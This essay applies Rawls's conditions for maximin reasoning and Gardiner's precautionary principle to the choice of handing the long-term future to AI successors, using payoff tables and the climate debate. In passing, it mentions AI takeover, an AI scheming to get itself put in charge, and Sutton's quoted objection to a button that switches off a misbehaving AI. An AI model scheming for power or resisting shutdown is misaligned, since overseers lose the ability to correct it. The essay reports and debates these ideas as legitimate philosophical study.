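# Rawls's conditions for maximin reasoning, applied to handing the future to AI successors

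## The choice to hand over the future, and two ways of making it

Succession, or handover, means that people deliberately and permanently give control of the long-term future to AI systems, whether or not humans survive alongside them. A handful of roboticists and computer scientists have looked forward to it since the 1980s, and by 2026 writers were debating it openly in magazines and newsletters. The alternative is continued human control, in which people keep the final say about the future, however much machines help them.

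Nobody can check beforehand how AI successors would turn out, so the choice to hand them the future is a problem for decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results aren't known in advance. One cautious rule, maximin, is to take the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The political philosopher John Rawls held that this rule is sensible only in special situations. Nobody seems to have worked through in print whether the choice about AI successors is one of them, and any attempt has to start by defining exactly what people would be choosing.

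### What counts as succession

Handing the future to AI successors is irreversible, unlike delegating tasks to AI. If a company lets an AI system write its software, its owners can still switch the system off and hire programmers. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), the fullest recent essay in favour of handoff, compares it to representative democracy, where voters also give power away. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, so an electorate that permanently abolished elections would be a closer comparison.

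Succession also differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control that nobody offered them. The AI researcher Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. A takeover might leave the world in the same state as a handover, with machines permanently in charge, but a rule for choosing doesn't apply to an event that nobody chooses. It can apply only to earlier decisions, such as how fast to build AI.

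The newer word "handoverism" blurs this a little. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) explains it as the idea that humanity will, or should, pass control to AI gently and by choice. That definition covers both a forecast and a recommendation, and people hold one without the other. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want rule by a benevolent AI but saw no alternative for humanity once superintelligence arrived. If the employee is right, there is no decision to analyse, because treating succession as a choice presupposes that humans could keep control.

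The word "deliberately" fits a slow handover less well. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a good handover might happen gradually: AIs take over more and more decisions because they are better at them, and digital minds gain political rights and eventually outnumber everyone else. Each generation of humans inherits the world from the last in much the same way, without anybody deciding that it should. Other writers call a process like this gradual disempowerment, and fear it. The essay's answer is that even a slow handover includes discrete steps, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. Those steps are choices in the full sense, and what follows applies to them.

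Humans might or might not survive such a handover. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a report by Sigal Samuel, describes "AI successionists" as people who would hand the world to AI even if humanity went extinct as a result. Teslo distinguishes them from a larger group who want humans to live on in comfort while an AI decides the direction of civilisation. The definition used here covers both groups, because both would permanently give up the final say. It excludes a third group, the technologists who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds, and who object to new AIs displacing them. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that talk of successionism hides the many people in this group, and thinks ordinary humans would die out on their path too. That may be true, but their choice is about what people should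 become, and different things are at stake.

### Who wants it and who does not

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for handing over the future in *Mind Children* (1988), which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, inheriting from it as children do. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, draws the same comparison. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off when it does the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked if he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

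Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises the circle that looks for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox attended the invitation-only symposium he held in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but attendance did not imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to stay a tool.

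Supporters of succession disagree about how much to check first, so they favour very different gambles. The successionists whom Vox describes think it wrong even to align AIs with human values, that is, to build them to pursue what humans care about. Bentham's Bulldog also fears locking in this century's moral beliefs, but would hand over the future only to AIs that had passed demanding tests. There would have to be strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. They would need stable preferences, a willingness to revise their values for good reasons, real talent at philosophy and far greater than human intelligence. They would also need a record of good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people made the large decisions mostly in consultation with them.

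On the other side, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that people like Sutton want to play "dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime. Teslo's objections apply even to a kind AI. She cannot see what democracy would mean under one, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how anybody could establish that it was benevolent. Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, so there is no cosmic standpoint from which a better species could outrank us. She does not defend keeping humanity exactly as it is, and thinks a humanism that tries to is too timid to win the argument.

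Positions have also changed. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk would not accept that digital minds should take over. In October 2026, Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system). Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humans.

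It is unclear how common the view is. Vox says that it is not fringe. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo judged that open enthusiasm for extinction is rare but that support for the gentler handover is alarmingly widespread. Both rely on what people in particular groups told them, which is some evidence of how common the view is within those groups.

### Choosing with and without probabilities

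Bengio's comparison to dice is, if anything, too optimistic, because anyone who throws dice knows the odds. Decision theorists classify choices by how much the chooser knows about the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but their terms vary. This report follows the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* in using *risk* for cases where the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. Under *uncertainty*, the chooser knows the outcomes but has no probabilities, or only partial or imprecise ones. Under *ignorance*, the chooser doesn't know all the possible outcomes.

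Drawing a ball from an urn shows the difference between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. If the urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, a bet on red is a risk. If the bettor knows that every ball is red or black, but not how many there are of each, the bettor faces uncertainty. If the urn might also hold something that nobody has thought of, that is ignorance. Uncertainty in this sense includes both knowing nothing about the mixture and knowing that between a third and two thirds of the balls are red.

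The maximin rule works without probabilities. The chooser finds the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. This requires only a ranking of outcomes, with no measure of how much better one is than another.

To maximize expected utility, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. The chooser therefore needs to know the probability of each outcome and how large its value is, not just how the outcomes rank.

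Maximin and expected utility can recommend different choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first alternative yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, while the second yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if the scenario with the 7 and the 15 has a probability of 0.99, expected utility is 6.99 for the first alternative and 14.90 for the second. Giving up so much to avoid a slightly worse worst case looks absurd, though it would look less absurd if a 5 meant starvation and a 6 did not. Because of examples like this, hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every situation, and Rawls confined it to a few.

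### The choice as a table

Applying either rule to succession requires options, circumstances and values. The table below has two options and three circumstances, which describe what the successors would be like if people put them in charge. In c1 they are conscious and good. In c2 they may be clever and busy, but they have no experience at all, so Faggella's flame has gone out. In c3 they create great and lasting suffering.

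| | c1: conscious and good | c2: no experience | c3: great and lasting suffering | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over | 100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Continued human control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The values are illustrative and don't come from the writers above, several of whom would object to them. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without handoff has less than a hundredth of the value of the best one, which would put the 10s below 1. Teslo might reject the 100, because she thinks even a benevolent successor takes away much of what makes a human future worth having. The 0 in c2 assumes that little else of value is left; if humans lived on happily beside unconscious machines, the entry would have to be higher. The table also lists three circumstances as though there were no others, which treats the choice as one of uncertainty when it may be one of ignorance.

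Under maximin, people should keep control, because the worst outcome of continued human control is worth 10 and the worst outcome of handing over is worth −100. Raising the value of the best outcome of handing over from 100 to a million would not change this. Neither would making that option's worst outcome less bad, as long as it was still worth less than 10.

For expected utility, write p1, p2 and p3 for the probabilities of the three circumstances, which add up to 1. Then:

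- Handing over: 100 × p1 + 0 × p2 − 100 × p3 = 100 × (p1 − p3)
- Continued human control: 10 × (p1 + p2 + p3) = 10

Handing over has the higher expected value when the probability of good successors (p1) exceeds that of cruel ones (p3) by more than 0.1. An optimist who puts the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets 50 for handing over, and should do it. A more pessimistic person with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0, and should not. Someone who can say only that p1 lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and p3 between 0.1 and 0.3, gets anything from 0 to 50. The 10 for human control falls inside that range, so this person cannot use the calculation to choose, and someone with no probabilities at all cannot do the calculation.

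A lack of probabilities is not a sufficient reason to use maximin, because other rules also do without them. One is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and the best that one could have had in the same circumstance. In the table, handing over risks a regret of 110, in c3, where people could have had 10 and got −100. Keeping control risks a regret of 90, in c1, where they could have had 100 and got 10. Minimax regret therefore agrees with maximin here, but by a narrow margin. If the value of good successors were above 120, it would recommend handing over, while maximin would still recommend keeping control. A defender of maximin therefore also has to explain why the gains that people forgo should count for so little.

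The row of 10s is the least realistic part of the table. It gives continued human control the same value whatever the successors would have been like, which is reasonable if nobody ever puts them in charge. But it also gives human control a single, modest and safe outcome. People who keep the final say could still fight ruinous wars, mistreat digital minds on a vast scale or lose control in the kind of takeover that Christiano fears. If any of those outcomes were worse than −100, handing over would be the maximin choice. The flat 10 is an idealisation that makes the two rules easy to compare, and it will have to be dropped later in the argument.

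## Rawls's three conditions

Rawls set out his conditions for maximin while asking which principles of justice people would choose if none of them knew what place in society they would have. He used maximin to explain why they would insist on equal rights. The conditions make most sense in that setting, so anyone who applies them elsewhere, such as to AI successors, has a lot to establish first.

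### The original position

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), Rawls calls this imagined choice the original position. The parties choose principles for the main institutions of their society, such as its constitution and economy, from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil hides their class, wealth, race, gender, talents, religion and aims in life, along with the history and resources of their society. They do know the general findings of economics, psychology and the other sciences. They also know that they will need certain goods whatever their aims turn out to be: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

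Each party acts like a trustee and tries to do as well as possible for the person it represents, without envy or benevolence towards the others. The parties compare the theories of justice on a list, two at a time, until they all agree on one. They don't bargain or invent principles of their own, and the agreement binds everyone permanently.

Rawls thinks they would agree on two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote. The other permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The main rival on the list is the principle of average utility, under which a society maximizes its members' average welfare.

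Rawls observes that his two principles of justice are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place. The enemy would pick the worst place, so the person would follow maximin and make the worst place as good as possible. But the parties have no such enemy and should not reason from false premises, so Rawls needs other grounds for maximin, which his three conditions are meant to provide. In a handover to AI, the enemy might be real. An AI that schemed to get itself put in charge would be something like an opponent in a game, which would give people a reason for maximin that Rawls's parties lack.

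### The three features

Maximin, Rawls says, is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", and he gives a sequence of tables in which following it becomes absurd. He did not soften this later. Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, agrees with his critic John Harsanyi, an economist, that using the rule in every case would be irrational. It becomes plausible only in situations with three features, which Rawls took from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). In the wording of *A Theory of Justice*:

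1. There must be "some reason for sharply discounting estimates of these probabilities". Knowledge of how likely the circumstances are might be "impossible, or at best extremely insecure".
2. The chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum stipend" that maximin makes certain.
3. The options that maximin rejects "have outcomes that one can hardly accept".

Maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, so using it requires a special reason to discount probabilities. Without one, Rawls thinks, the natural choice would be the decision with the highest expected gain. Insecure probability estimates are a good reason, especially when the decision is fundamental and the chooser has to justify it to other people. The three conditions work best together, and the model case for maximin meets all of them to the highest degree.

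Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. A person can make one of three decisions (d1 to d3) in three possible circumstances (c1 to c3), and nothing the person does affects which circumstance is real.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Maximin selects d3 because its worst outcome is a gain of $500, while the worst outcomes of d1 and d2 are losses of $700 and $800. The rule's name is short for *maximum minimorum*, Latin for the greatest of the minima.

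The table alone can't show whether maximin is sensible here. If the three circumstances are equally likely, expected gain also favours d3, at about $633 against about $433 for each of the others. The two rules favour different choices only when c1 is unlikely. If c2 and c3 are equally likely, d2 has the highest expected gain once the probability of c1 drops below about 0.21. A chooser who could rule out such a low probability would not need maximin to reach d3. One who couldn't would have to consider what $500 is worth to them and how losing $800 would affect them, which the table doesn't show.

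### How the original position meets the conditions

The veil of ignorance leaves the parties with no basis for estimating what their society is probably like or where in it they will probably end up. Their choice must also seem reasonable to their descendants, which counts against gambling on a guess. Rawls adds that the parties know even less than a table of outcomes suggests, because they can't list the possible circumstances. They are therefore in a position of ignorance rather than uncertainty, which is why he claims only "a relation" between his principles and the maximin rule. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, attributes part of the difficulty to the parties choosing principles rather than institutions. This means they can hardly tell what social positions there will be, let alone their chances of occupying any of them.

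Rawls has to argue for the satisfactory minimum, because it does not follow from the veil. He argues that if his two principles give a workable theory of justice and are compatible with a reasonably efficient economy, then even the worst place in the resulting society is good enough, and there may be little reason to try for better. Much of the book's Part Two, which applies the principles to institutions over some 170 pages, tries to show this. He thinks the argument is practically decisive if liberty has priority, meaning that people would not trade their basic liberties for economic gains. Someone who wants to use maximin against a handover would similarly have to show that a future under human control would be satisfactory.

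The principle of average utility might lead to intolerable outcomes, since it might permit slavery or serfdom, or at least serious losses of liberty, whenever others gained enough. *A Theory of Justice* offers this as an illustration, without arguing that it would happen. *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* uses a milder and more believable case, in which a large majority benefits from limiting the political liberties and religious freedom of a small, weak minority. Rawls admits that utilitarians may dispute this too. But the parties have an alternative that excludes such outcomes, so they have no good reason to risk them.

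That last step depends on the rival option. In the restatement, Rawls makes two separate comparisons. The first sets his principles against average utility alone, and there he relies mainly on maximin reasoning. In the second, the rival keeps equal liberties and fair opportunity, but uses average utility with a guaranteed social minimum in place of the rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. Rawls doesn't use maximin at all in this comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that once every option protects basic liberties, opportunities and a social minimum, maximin is no longer a rational strategy, even in the original position.

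Rawls's conditions apply to a comparison between particular options. They might hold when the alternative to continued human control is a single, irrevocable handover, but fail when it is a staged handover in which people can reverse each step if the successors turn out badly.

Readers have often missed this because Rawls's rule about the least advantaged, the difference principle, resembles maximin in attending to whoever or whatever is worst off. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the principle of distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things", and in 2001 he called his failure to explain this in the original book a serious fault. A person can therefore accept his conditions for maximin and reject his views on inequality.

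### What the restatement changes

In the restatement, Rawls calls the best of the worst outcomes, which maximin secures, the "guaranteeable level". In the table of dollars it is 5, and in the table about AI successors it is 10, the worst outcome of continued human control. For the parties in the original position, it is the situation of the least advantaged people in a society that fully realises the two principles. Rawls says he never meant it as a natural subsistence line, below which a person's welfare plunges, as some readers had thought.

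Every choice has a guaranteeable level, which is the best worst-case outcome among the options, and it can be dreadful. If every option might end in famine, maximin still selects the one whose worst famine is mildest. Rawls's condition requires the guaranteeable level to be good enough to live with.

With the new term, Rawls rewords the three conditions:

1. The parties have "no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities of the possible social circumstances" that affect their fundamental interests.
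2. It must be rational for them not to care much about gains above the guaranteeable level, and this is so when that level is "itself quite satisfactory".
3. The worst outcomes of all the other options are "significantly below the guaranteeable level".

The condition about the minimum has changed the most. The older wording describes what the chooser cares about, while the newer one concerns how good the secured outcome is. For example, Faggella, who hopes that AI will carry consciousness much further than humans can, might agree that a human future would be quite satisfactory and still care enormously about the better one. His case seems to meet the newer test but not the older one, unless it is irrational of him to care so much. Anyone applying the condition to AI therefore has to decide which test to use.

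Rawls moved away from the chooser's attitudes because critics took him to be assuming that people are timid. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, for instance, presents the result as depending partly on psychological assumptions about the choosers. Mandle points out that Rawls did not simply stipulate that the parties would accept maximin, and quotes him as saying that to do so "would indeed have been no argument at all". In the restatement, the parties are cautious, whatever they feel about risk, because they are responsible as trustees for somebody else's basic rights.

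The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to buying insurance, which both cautious and reckless people have reason to do. Even a party who knew they represented a keen gambler should not gamble with that person's liberties, since someone born into a repressive society might never get the chance to gamble. People deciding on a handover would also be choosing for nearly everyone else, including people not yet born, so their own taste for risk would be a poor guide.

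It is harder to say what the satisfactory minimum consists of. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, answers critics who find Rawls's account of it imprecise, or who think it relies on unrealistic assumptions about how quickly extra goods lose their value. He argues that they have misread Rawls, because the minimum the parties seek is not an amount of all-purpose goods and the difference principle does not supply it. This is in slight tension with Rawls's definition of the guaranteeable level, since a society that realises both of his principles also realises the difference principle. But it fits Rawls's remark that the maximin reasoning strongly supports the equal liberties and gives little support to the difference principle. The parties refuse to gamble with a minimum that consists mainly of their standing as free and equal citizens, along with enough means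 to make use of it.

If Kaufman is right, the matching question about AI is whether people under continued human control would keep the things they could not reasonably give up. They could be rich and comfortable and still lose those things.

### Which conditions carry the weight

None of the three conditions has to hold fully. Rawls says it is enough if the other options have altogether intolerable worst outcomes, the guaranteeable level is reasonably satisfactory, and probabilities are at least partly lacking. In the comparison with average utility, he gives the missing probabilities a "relatively minor role" and treats the other two conditions as crucial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to suggest that the parties should still choose his principles if a thinner veil let them know something about their chances.

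This may look odd, since maximin is a rule for people without probabilities. The table of dollars helps to explain it, although Rawls doesn't use it this way. With c2 and c3 equally likely, d2 had the highest expected gain once the probability of c1 was below about 0.21. If the chooser needs $500 for rent, and each dollar beyond that is worth only a hundredth as much to them, the threshold drops to about 0.0027, or one in 370. If losing $700 or $800 would also ruin them, and is as bad as a loss of $100,000 would be on the original scale, the threshold drops to about one in 29,000. To prefer d3, the chooser then needs to know only that c1 isn't extremely improbable. So when the minimum is satisfactory and the alternative is intolerable, most disagreements about probabilities don't affect the choice.

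Rawls would not object to the calculation's use of expected utility. He discusses a similar picture, in which everyone's utility curve bends sharply at the level that can be guaranteed, falling steeply below it and staying almost flat above it. He says any theory of justice can be expressed as maximising a suitably "doctored" utility function. Such a function shows which interests the theory treats as fundamental, but doesn't explain why they are fundamental. Someone who defends maximin about AI can likewise accept expected utility, but must justify the claim that utility bends sharply at the level that can be guaranteed.

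Rawls also had a tactical reason for playing down the probabilities, which was to avoid problems in the theory of probability. He stipulates that a usable probability must rest on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. This excludes the Bayesian view that a person's own degrees of confidence are enough. As an example of how little the general facts settle, he notes that history records more aristocracies, theocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but he does not think this shows how likely a given society is to be one of them. He claims only that the first condition holds well enough not to put the rest of the argument in doubt.

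Rawls also says that the parties do not need maximin itself, which he calls "a useful heuristic device". Looking at the worst outcomes makes people ask what their fundamental interests are, which they seldom do in ordinary life. Once they have answered that question, they can defend their choice directly by pointing to the interests that the other option would put at risk.

Having no idea how AI successors would turn out is not enough, on Rawls's conditions, to justify keeping humans in control, though people sometimes argue that it is. It establishes at most the condition on probabilities, which has the least weight. Nobody knows the odds of enjoying a randomly chosen novel either, and that is no reason to choose novels by the worst case. Someone arguing for caution must also show that the worst outcome of human control would be acceptable and that the worst outcome of a handover would not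 be. A rough estimate of the probability of good successors is also not enough to answer a maximin argument. Rawls's reasoning still applies if the range of plausible probabilities is wide and the other two conditions hold.

### A checklist

The table below turns the conditions into tests for any choice between a cautious option and the alternatives. Its descriptions of a fully met condition come from the restatement. The other descriptions extend these, drawing partly on Rawls's distinction between risk and uncertainty, which depends on whether there is objective evidence for the probabilities.

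| Condition | Holds fully | Holds partly | Does not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable probabilities | The concept of probability does not even apply | Some evidence bears on the probabilities, but it is sketchy or supports only wide ranges | Frequencies, actuarial tables or well-understood causes give the probabilities |
| A satisfactory minimum | The worst outcome of the cautious option is completely satisfactory | That outcome is acceptable, but people have some reason to want more | That outcome is bad, or gains above it matter greatly |
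| Intolerable alternatives | The worst outcome of every rival is far below the minimum and altogether intolerable | Those outcomes are significantly below the minimum, but people could bear them or recover | Some rival has a worst outcome close to the minimum or above it |

Rawls doesn't explain how to assess every case in which the three conditions are only partly met. Apart from the ideal case and the one combination he calls sufficient, the assessment is a matter of judgment.

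A poor fallback weakens a maximin argument in two ways, because the tests for the minimum and for the alternatives both depend on the guaranteeable level. Suppose continued human control could end in a ruinous war. The guaranteeable level is then the value of that war, not the comfortable 10 in the table about AI successors. This makes the minimum less satisfactory and narrows the gap between it and the worst that successors might do.

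The conditions are also difficult to carry over to AI. *A Theory of Justice* presents them as features of situations in general, but the restatement claims only that they make maximin rational for people who are agreeing on principles of justice. Rawls never argued that they suffice for a decision about technology. His parties also consider a narrower range of dangers than a writer about AI might, because he assumes that the losses of liberty they fear could happen in realistic social circumstances. Without such a limit, an imaginative person could find an intolerable outcome for every option, including human control, and maximin's recommendation would depend on which outcomes people had imagined. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later made realism a separate condition.

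## Gardiner's precautionary principle

Under a precautionary principle, people guard against a danger before anyone has proved it is real. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, traces the idea to Sweden and West Germany in the late 1960s. It spread quickly, and the European Parliament referred to it in 27 resolutions between 1992 and 1999. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, complained that it still had no commonly accepted definition and no criteria for putting it into practice, and he used Rawls's conditions to supply some.

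### Too strong or too weak

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage are not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but governments must still decide what to do. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the costs and benefits of each policy, weighted by likelihood, so an honest analyst would already count dangers that science hasn't proved. Clarke therefore thinks that weak versions like this one are only advice on how to do cost-benefit analysis properly.

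Strong versions of the principle have more content. In 1994 the European "Seas at Risk" conference declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it. But precautions have worst cases too. The philosopher Neil Manson imagined that cutting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, might lead the United States into a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. A strong principle would forbid the cuts for that reason, but it would also forbid carrying on without them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that strict testing of a new drug, a typical precaution, can lead to the deaths of patients whom the drug would have saved.

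Clarke suggests that people seldom notice the paradox because they apply the principle to one proposed action at a time and never to the precaution itself. They could easily miss it with AI successors too. A strong precautionary principle forbids a handover because it might end in great suffering, but it also forbids continued human control because that might end in a ruinous war.

### The four conditions

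Maximin avoids the paradox because it compares options. As long as people can rank the worst outcomes, no option will have a better worst outcome than all the others without being permitted, and ties are permitted too, so the rule always allows at least one option. (The ranking may be hard, as Clarke notes, if one policy risks extreme warming and another extreme famine.) Like Rawls, Gardiner confines maximin to special situations. His Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle is to use it when four conditions hold. The first three, which Clarke quotes, are almost the same as Rawls's: the choosers lack information about probabilities or have reason to discount it sharply, they care relatively little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds a fourth, that the outcomes considered must be "in some appropriate sense 'realistic'",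 so that only credible threats count (quoted in Hopster 2021, *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*). Later writers have interpreted the first three in different ways. Jonathan Aldred, for example, takes the second to mean that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh.

His everyday example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is buying insurance. Suppose a family owns a house worth $300,000 and can insure it for $900 a year. At worst, the family loses $900 with insurance and the house without it. If they would hardly miss the $900 and could not recover from losing the house, the second and third conditions hold. House fires are also a realistic threat. The first condition fits badly, because insurers set premiums from long records of claims, so usable probabilities exist even if the family never looks them up. Expected utility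 would also recommend insurance if ruin is bad enough. The example supports the idea that people reasonably give up small gains to rule out ruin, but it doesn't show that they need maximin to justify this.

Climate change is a harder test. In *Ethics and climate change*, Gardiner (2010) finds that it easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since some of the projected impacts are catastrophic. Whether it meets the condition about probabilities is more debatable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, attaches probabilities to many of its projections, but most of these probabilities rest on expert judgment rather than on known causal mechanisms. Someone who distrusts such subjective probabilities can treat climate change as a case of uncertainty, but Gardiner adds that anyone who trusts them already has good reason to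 act, because many of the probabilities are high and the damage is substantial.

Gardiner calls the condition about gains the contentious one. Sunstein objected that this condition threatens to confine the principle to trivial cases, and that global warming fails to meet it because preventing warming would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Gardiner replied that a large sum can still buy something unimportant. If people could rule out climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by getting their luxury goods two years later, they might care little about the delay, whatever it cost in dollars.

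The two years resemble the delay in a calculation by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Gardiner (2004) had quoted in an earlier article. If preventing climate change cost the United States 2 per cent of its national product forever, income per person would double by 2062 instead of 2060. The arithmetic is sound, because income that doubles in about 63 years grows by about 1.1 per cent a year and so makes up a 2 per cent loss in just under two years. But the example assumes that the precaution guarantees a decent life for everyone, and people who have no luxuries to postpone might bear the cost in some other way. Gardiner accepts that working out this condition is likely to take "a substantive project in normative ethics".

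### Leaving the original position

Rawls argued in detail that one imaginary choice meets his conditions, but a real government's decision is very different. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, think the move from one to the other fails. They mainly criticise the philosopher Henry Shue, who also argues from Rawls. Shue compares ambitious and unambitious policies for cutting emissions. In his view, the ambitious policy has costs that people can accept, while the unambitious one might end in the collapse of civilisation. Nobody knows how probable that is, and there might be no second chance. Shue concludes that people must not take that risk.

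Steigleder and colleagues object that Rawls could build his situation to suit the argument. His parties have well-defined options and all face the same decision, so one of them can stand for everybody. In climate policy, no single party can choose for everyone. A government that imposes unpopular measures may lose power to one that does nothing, and polluting industries may move to countries with looser rules. The options are also vague, because nobody knows in enough detail what a global energy system without carbon emissions would look like or how to build it in time. Succession has both problems. A government that refuses to hand control to AI has decided only for its own territory, and "continued human control" could mean anything from a ban on advanced AI to people approving whatever their machines propose.

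Real choosers also differ from Rawls's parties in why they are ignorant. Rawls stipulates that his parties don't know their place in society, to stop them favouring themselves, and no research could tell them. Real choosers lack information. If they have good evidence that a danger is remote, they have no reason to ignore it, so they can't claim that Rawls's first condition holds without looking at the evidence. They can also often learn more. If a trial would settle the matter in five years, they can wait for the result, and the worst outcome of waiting may be better than those of the original two options. Hopster similarly distinguishes preliminary findings, which may call for more research, from uncertainty that comes from the nature of the system itself, which research is unlikely to reduce soon.

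The two kinds of chooser are also unsure of different things. Rawls's parties know little about their society, but which person in it they will be matters most to them. Imagine a society where one person in a hundred is a slave. A party doesn't know whether they will be that person, but somebody will be, and that person can complain to whoever chose the society. Policy-makers are unsure what the circumstances are, such as how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. If it turns out to be less sensitive than they feared, nobody suffers the worst case. Likewise, the cruel successors of c3 in the table about AI successors may never exist. So anyone who accepts Rawls's argument because it protects the people who will actually be at the bottom needs a further reason to follow maximin in policy.

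The people who bear the burden of a precaution may also not be the people it protects. Shue acknowledges this about climate policy, where people today would bear the burden of preventing a catastrophe that would fall on later generations. He therefore argues on moral rather than prudential grounds that risking other people's catastrophe for one's own comfort would exploit them. His argument applies fairly well to a handover, because living people would choose it and their descendants would have to live with it.

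Gardiner's argument doesn't rely on the original position, so objections to the veil of ignorance don't affect it. He argues that maximin, once restricted, fits the cases in which people already think precaution is right, and that it avoids the charge of forbidding everything. His principle is therefore only as well supported as those cases. One of them, insurance, doesn't require maximin, and another, climate change, is the matter in dispute.

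Steigleder and colleagues say in a footnote that the differences from Rawls's setting matter less to them than the possibility that measures against climate change are seriously risky too, so that the choice isn't between a possible catastrophe and a modest cost. A defender of Gardiner can accept that objection. If the measures are that risky, the cautious option has no secure minimum, and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

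### Which outcomes are realistic

To apply the fourth condition, people need a way to tell realistic outcomes from fanciful ones. Clarke observes that Gardiner makes little progress toward finding one, and that Gardiner admits this.

An obvious candidate is a probability below which people may ignore a danger. Risk analysts call this a *de minimis* threshold, after the legal maxim that courts ignore trifles. Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace its use for risks to the US Food and Drug Administration in the 1980s. The agency argued that many substances can in principle cause cancer but are extremely unlikely to do so in the quantities people use. Carter and Peterson think it would be absurd to take precautions against the one in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives.

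Hopster notices that Gardiner's conditions seem to conflict, because they set a threshold for probabilities in a principle meant for people who have none. If choosers knew nothing about an outcome's probability, they couldn't tell whether it was what he calls a "real possibility". He therefore reads the first condition as requiring that probabilities be unclear, not absent. Any evidence that makes an outcome credible also supports some probability for it, even if only a wide range. In his invented example, scientists put the probability that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at between 1 and 18 per cent.

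A wide range of probabilities can show that a danger is real and still be useless for cost-benefit analysis. Hopster considers a catastrophe whose probability lies anywhere from 0.001 to 10 per cent. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is between $10 million and $100 billion. A $1 billion precaution could therefore cost anywhere from a hundred times the expected loss to a hundredth of it. Hopster would plan for the 10 per cent, provided there are scientific grounds for regarding the whole range as realistic.

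Carter and Peterson raise a puzzle about estimates that people don't fully trust. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is correct. Multiplying the two gives one in 100 billion, which is clearly wrong because it makes the substance look safer the less anyone trusts the estimate. The alternative is to keep the two figures separate and set a threshold for each. But then a tiny drop in confidence could turn a negligible risk into one that calls for precautions, even if the estimated risk had become far smaller.

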